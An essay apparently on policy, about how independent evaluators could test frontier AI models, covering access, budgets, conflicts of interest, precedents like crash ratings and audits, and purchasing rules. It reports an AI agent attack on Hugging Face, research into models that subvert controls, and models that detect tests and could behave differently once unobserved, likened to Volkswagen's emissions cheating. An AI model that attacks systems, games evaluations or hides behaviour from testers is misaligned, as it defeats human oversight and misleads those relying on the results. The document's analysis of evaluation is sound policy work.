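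OpenAI had not published a false score, and the lower of its original figures matched Epoch AI's result. The outside test still gave customers a better idea of the model they could actually buy. But an independent evaluator also has to choose settings, and may choose badly, as OpenAI thought ARC Prize had done. To make settings fair, evaluators need either an agreed protocol or two clearly labelled scores for each model, and once they have one of these, it matters less who runs the test.

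Independent testing prevents selective publication only if the evaluator decides what to publish. Most of the benchmarks that Baack and colleagues counted appeared in only one developer's announcements, and if each developer hired an outsider to run the same tests, the other developers' results would still be missing. Arena was an outside organisation, yet it let developers keep disappointing results private. An evaluator can prevent this by setting the tests and models in advance and promising to publish every result.

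Adamczewski and Bloom took this approach in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). They cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about AI in research mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." A developer that announces ten solved problems may have tried 20 or 2,000, a success rate of 50% or 0.5%. They therefore chose 68 problems that were still open in August 2026 and gave five AI systems the same budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

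Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, which has done paid work for OpenAI, and an OpenAI model came first. This conflict of interest matters less here than it would on most benchmarks, because the problems are on a public website, every system faced the same ones, and a solution counts only if the proof-checking program Lean accepts it. A reader who distrusts Epoch AI can run the same check on a proof.

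## Who has the access, skill and authority to enforce a standard

Outsiders can test an unreleased AI model only if the company agrees or the law requires it to give them access. They also need skilled staff and have to finish while the results still matter. Government, industry and civil society each meet some of these requirements, but the organization with the best tests may not be able to make companies use them.

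### Access to unreleased models

Developers can test their own models, but they can't test each other's before release. A standards body run by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would need permission to test its members' unreleased models, just as an outsider would, at least until the members signed a contract to share them.

The US government has had a fair amount of access to AI models. According to The Next Web, the government's testing centre has carried out more than 40 evaluations since 2024, but under agreements with only two companies. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in 2026. Before that, the centre couldn't have compared unreleased models from OpenAI and Google, even with a perfect protocol.

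Britain's institute has sometimes had very little time to test a model before release. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that the British institute received an early version of an Anthropic model on 22 September 2025, apparently Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out a week later. Anthropic does not store the evaluator's questions during such tests, which makes them less likely to end up in training data.

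*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) finds that outside evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. One company could give its evaluator a week with the finished chatbot, and another a month with a version that has no safeguards. Even if both evaluators ran the same benchmark, their scores would measure different things, so a protocol standard for unreleased models also has to cover access.

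Civil society groups have had their deepest access so far through "embedded" assessments, in which outsiders work inside the company. OpenAI and Anthropic promised these after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in summer 2026. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

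In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Depending on the task, they can see training data, source code and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). Their tasks differ a great deal:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them.
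- METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and will set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will help to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

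Critics say the assessors' access falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, its staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet.

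*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's account of its publication terms with OpenAI. Under these terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can tell readers how a removal affects its conclusions. It can publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal.

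### Turning access into evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how outside evaluators can produce useful results now that companies have promised them access. An evaluator could spend months inside a company and still learn nothing that would help a reader compare its models with a rival's. For example, OpenAI's four assessors are studying different questions, and none appears to be running a common benchmark.

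Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too soon to talk about "verifying" and "auditing". Companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies do report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests.

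*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests asking what any evaluation measured and what claims that supports. If an evaluator with full access finds that a model refuses 98 of 100 requests for help with a dangerous virus, the result supports a claim about how the safeguards handle those 100 requests. It doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge, or that an attacker who kept rewording a request would fail.

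More access would help this evaluator only if they used it for a better test, such as running the model without safeguards. They would also need a threshold set in advance, which STREAM asks developers to report. Without one, the developer and a critic could disagree about whether 98% is reassuring or alarming.

Google DeepMind has tried a narrower kind of access that suits benchmarks well. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests of a private model in a cryptographically secure environment, designed so that the developer can't read the questions and the evaluator can't copy the model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, which works on AI auditing, took no payment for its part in the pilot and refuses cash from leading AI companies.

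A double-blind test would have prevented the main problem with FrontierMath, which was that OpenAI could read nearly all the solutions. An evaluator could also use the same secret questions for several companies. But someone would still have to choose the scaffold and budget, and a faulty harness might be harder to notice when neither side can see the whole test.

### Staff and money

The American centre has a small budget, though accounts of it differ. The 2026 spending agreement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, gives the centre "up to $10,000,000" of at least $55 million for NIST's AI work. In a budget presentation, NIST (2026) puts the centre's current funding at $11 million and proposes raising it to $28 million in 2027, while cutting the agency's laboratory programmes from about $844 million to $729 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the centre's operating budget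 at $15 million and estimates that it needs at least $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under the president's AI Action Plan.

The full $28 million requested for 2027 would cover a third of that estimate. The estimate may be too high, because the Institute for Progress is campaigning for more money, but Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also told Congress that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). The experiment in which an agent published an iPhone app cost about $1,000, so $10 million would pay for 10,000 such runs and leave nothing for salaries.

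Money is only part of the problem. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that advanced AI is exposing limits in today's testing and in how the United States governs new risks. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* gives an example from outside testing, stating that the federal government lacked the "staff, mandate, and technical capacity" to foresee trends such as AI's growing demand for energy.

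Britain has built up more expertise. The government gave the predecessor of the UK AI Security Institute £100 million to start work in 2023, and the institute now has more than 100 technical staff. Several of its leaders came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and its interim director was the chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. A government can evidently hire such people if it pays for them and gives them interesting work.

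Some non-profits have budgets similar to the American centre's. The gifts Epoch AI lists come to roughly $10 million a year since 2022. But deep assessments take a lot of labour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, a total of two person-years. Giving each of the six companies in the White House Accord the same attention twice a year would require 24 full-time evaluators.

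Twenty-four people is a small number for an industry of this size, but few people can do the work and most of them know each other. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the top AI companies. One of METR's lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to a researcher who has joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that he joined the board after the investigation ended.

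People also move between these organisations quickly. Among the contributors to the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues about California's AI law, one now works at Anthropic, one at OpenAI, and two at Coefficient Giving, Epoch AI's main donor. According to a report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four outside assessors, for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined.

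A ban on hiring from AI companies would remove many of the best candidates. Evaluators could instead disclose their staff's ties to AI companies and keep people who recently left a developer from assessing it. General contractors could also evaluate AI systems. Booz Allen, a large defence contractor, already does so for its clients, and its head of AI complained to Curi that many evaluations ignore how much a model's answers vary with the prompt. Such firms have fewer personal ties to the developers, though many sell AI services themselves.

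According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the supply of evaluators would grow if the law required independent checks, because a guaranteed market would attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. This seems likely in the long run, but if the requirement took effect before the supply had grown, companies would have to hire whoever was available.

### Speed and the power to compel

Developers can change a test much faster than a government can, but they aren't necessarily quicker to agree on one. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a joint standards body in September 2026 and didn't expect to launch it until early 2027. Civil society groups can act quickly once a model is on sale.

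Deep assessments are slow, whoever does them. Apollo Research spent four months inside OpenAI, about twice the time between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. A standard that required this much work for every version would delay releases considerably, so a regulator would probably have to combine an occasional long assessment with a short set of benchmarks for each new version.

Only a government can force a company to take part in testing. The European Commission already has such powers, while the American and British institutes rely on agreements. An industry body could expel a member that broke its rules, but it couldn't inspect a company that never joined. A civil society group can publish a poor score or report that a company refused to be tested, but this puts pressure on the company only if customers care.

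The current White House would rather leave the matter to the companies. An official told Curi that the companies "need to come to a consensus on what they want". As a compromise, the think tank CNAS (2025) suggests that officials prepare a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary arrangements prove inadequate. This would give companies a reason to cooperate and save the government from inventing a system during a crisis.

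A government can compel testing without running the tests itself. According to MINT Research, AVERI points out that companies that sign the EU's code must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. But a legal duty achieves little without an agreed way to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology found that the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's proposed federal framework rely on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist".

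### Three precedents

People who want outside testing of AI often cite crash ratings and financial audits. NIST's tests of face recognition software get less attention, though they look more like a benchmark.

| | Euro NCAP crash ratings | US company accounts | NIST face recognition tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | An association of governments, motoring clubs, consumer groups and insurers | A private accounting board, under a federal regulator | NIST |
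| Who runs the tests? | Approved laboratories | Private auditors, whom a public board inspects | NIST |
| Who pays? | The members, and carmakers for some of their own cars | The companies | The US government |
| Why do companies comply? | Good ratings sell cars | The law requires it | Customers look at the results |

Carmakers resisted Euro NCAP at first but accepted it because good ratings sell cars. A new type of car must pass official crash tests before anyone can sell it in Europe, and Euro NCAP's stars show buyers how far it exceeds that legal minimum. A government could likewise decide which AI models are too dangerous to release, and an independent body could rank the rest.

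Euro NCAP makes its tests harder every few years, and it dates its ratings so that buyers don't compare old ones with new ones. The Fiat Punto earned five stars in 2005 and none when it was retested in 2017. The car had changed little, but the tests had become much stricter and its rivals had added safety equipment. AI evaluators could also date their scores.

Financial reporting took much longer to develop. After the crash of 1929, Congress passed laws in 1933 and 1934 requiring companies that sell shares to the public to publish audited accounts. The accounts follow common rules, known as generally accepted accounting principles, which a private board has written since 1973. But nobody outside the profession inspected the auditors until 2002, when the frauds at Enron and WorldCom led Congress to create the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board.

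The 2002 law let companies go on paying their auditors, but it requires independent directors, rather than managers, to hire them. It also bars an audit firm from selling most kinds of consulting to a company it audits. In 2023 the new board still found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits it reviewed, though it picks many of them because they are riskier.

An AI auditor would have a harder job than a financial auditor. A financial auditor can ask a bank to confirm that a company has $5 million, but no comparable record could confirm that a model is unable to help someone make a weapon. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best third-party assessments of AI lack features that are standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of one system over a limited time to continuous checks that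 would hold up even against deception. Stating the level would at least show readers how much an auditor had been able to see.

NIST has tested face recognition software since 2000. Developers send it their programs, and it runs them on its own computers, using photographs that the developers haven't seen. Every program performs the same task under the same conditions, and NIST publishes the error rates under the developers' names. It also limits how often a developer can submit a program, which makes it harder to try many versions and keep the one that scored best by chance.

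The tests can reveal things that companies don't advertise. In 2019 NIST reported on 189 programs from 99 developers. Many of the programs wrongly matched photographs of two different people far more often for some ethnic groups than for others, and the rates commonly differed by a factor of 10 to 100. A buyer could look up which programs had the smallest differences.

Taking part was voluntary, however, and Amazon did not submit its well-known program for that study, saying it ran as a cloud service and didn't fit NIST's test. AI developers could make the same objection more strongly, because their largest models need specialised data centres and a stolen copy would be extremely valuable. NIST would probably have to send its questions to the developer's computers or use a secure environment like the one in Google DeepMind's pilot.

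### Where the comparisons fail

A car design usually stays on sale for several years, so a rating remains useful for most of that time. An AI company may replace its best model after two months. It can also change the instructions or safeguards around a model without changing the name, so a score may describe a product that customers can no longer buy.

Crash testers also agree on what they want to prevent. A dummy's sensors measure the forces on its head and chest, and decades of research connect those forces to injuries. Designing a car to do well on the test is fairly harmless, because a car that protects its dummies better will usually protect people better too. But in *AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser et al. (2026) warn that people can improve the measurement and lose sight of its purpose. For example, a developer can raise its score on a programming benchmark without making the model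 better at a customer's work.

The most serious difference is that some AI models, unlike cars in a crash test, can tell when someone is testing them. Gasser et al. report direct evidence of this and add that models can also detect what a test is for. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could use this knowledge to behave well during an evaluation and differently afterwards.

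Volkswagen has cheated on other tests, though. In 2015 it admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found high emissions by measuring the exhaust during ordinary driving.

AI evaluators can copy that method by studying how models behave in real use. But the company owns the records of what a model did for its users, whereas anyone can drive a car with a sensor on its exhaust pipe. A model might also learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the company intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers cheated deliberately. To check for this, evaluators need access to logs and to the model's internal workings. The problem is probably smaller for most comparisons of ordinary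 ability, since the developer wants a high score and will investigate a surprisingly low one.

### Purchasing rules

Customers can require a test without waiting for a new law, and in two of the three precedents customers were the main reason companies took part. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing laws on buying goods and services, measuring performance and using evidence in policy already authorize US agencies to demand much more rigorous evaluations than the static benchmarks and short trials they often rely on.

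An agency could write the requirements into its contracts, much as Taylor suggests for his public tests. The supplier would provide the full logs and scores for a few named benchmarks, all run with one protocol by an evaluator the agency chose. The supplier would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model. If several agencies used the same clause, a supplier could run the tests once and use the results for all of them, and private buyers such as banks could copy the wording.

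The Defense Department would be a good place to start, because it already tests most of what it buys. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the department write its own tests instead of relying on its suppliers' tests, and that it continue to benchmark systems after buying them. Continued benchmarking directly addresses the problem of models that change after the sale.

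However, officials can also use purchasing power to favour or punish a supplier. The Next Web describes Anthropic as "partially blacklisted" by the US government, and a testing requirement could become another way to do this. Publishing the pass mark and every bidder's scores would make such misuse harder. A government that depends on one company's model may also be unwilling to enforce its own rule if that model fails, since it would have to stop using it.

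Purchasing rules are better suited to comparing useful abilities than to preventing disasters. A tax office has good reason to ask which model reads forms most accurately, but much less reason to pay for a test of whether that model could help design a virus. A purchasing contract also doesn't cover a model that the developer keeps for its own research, and the Hugging Face attack began with such a model.
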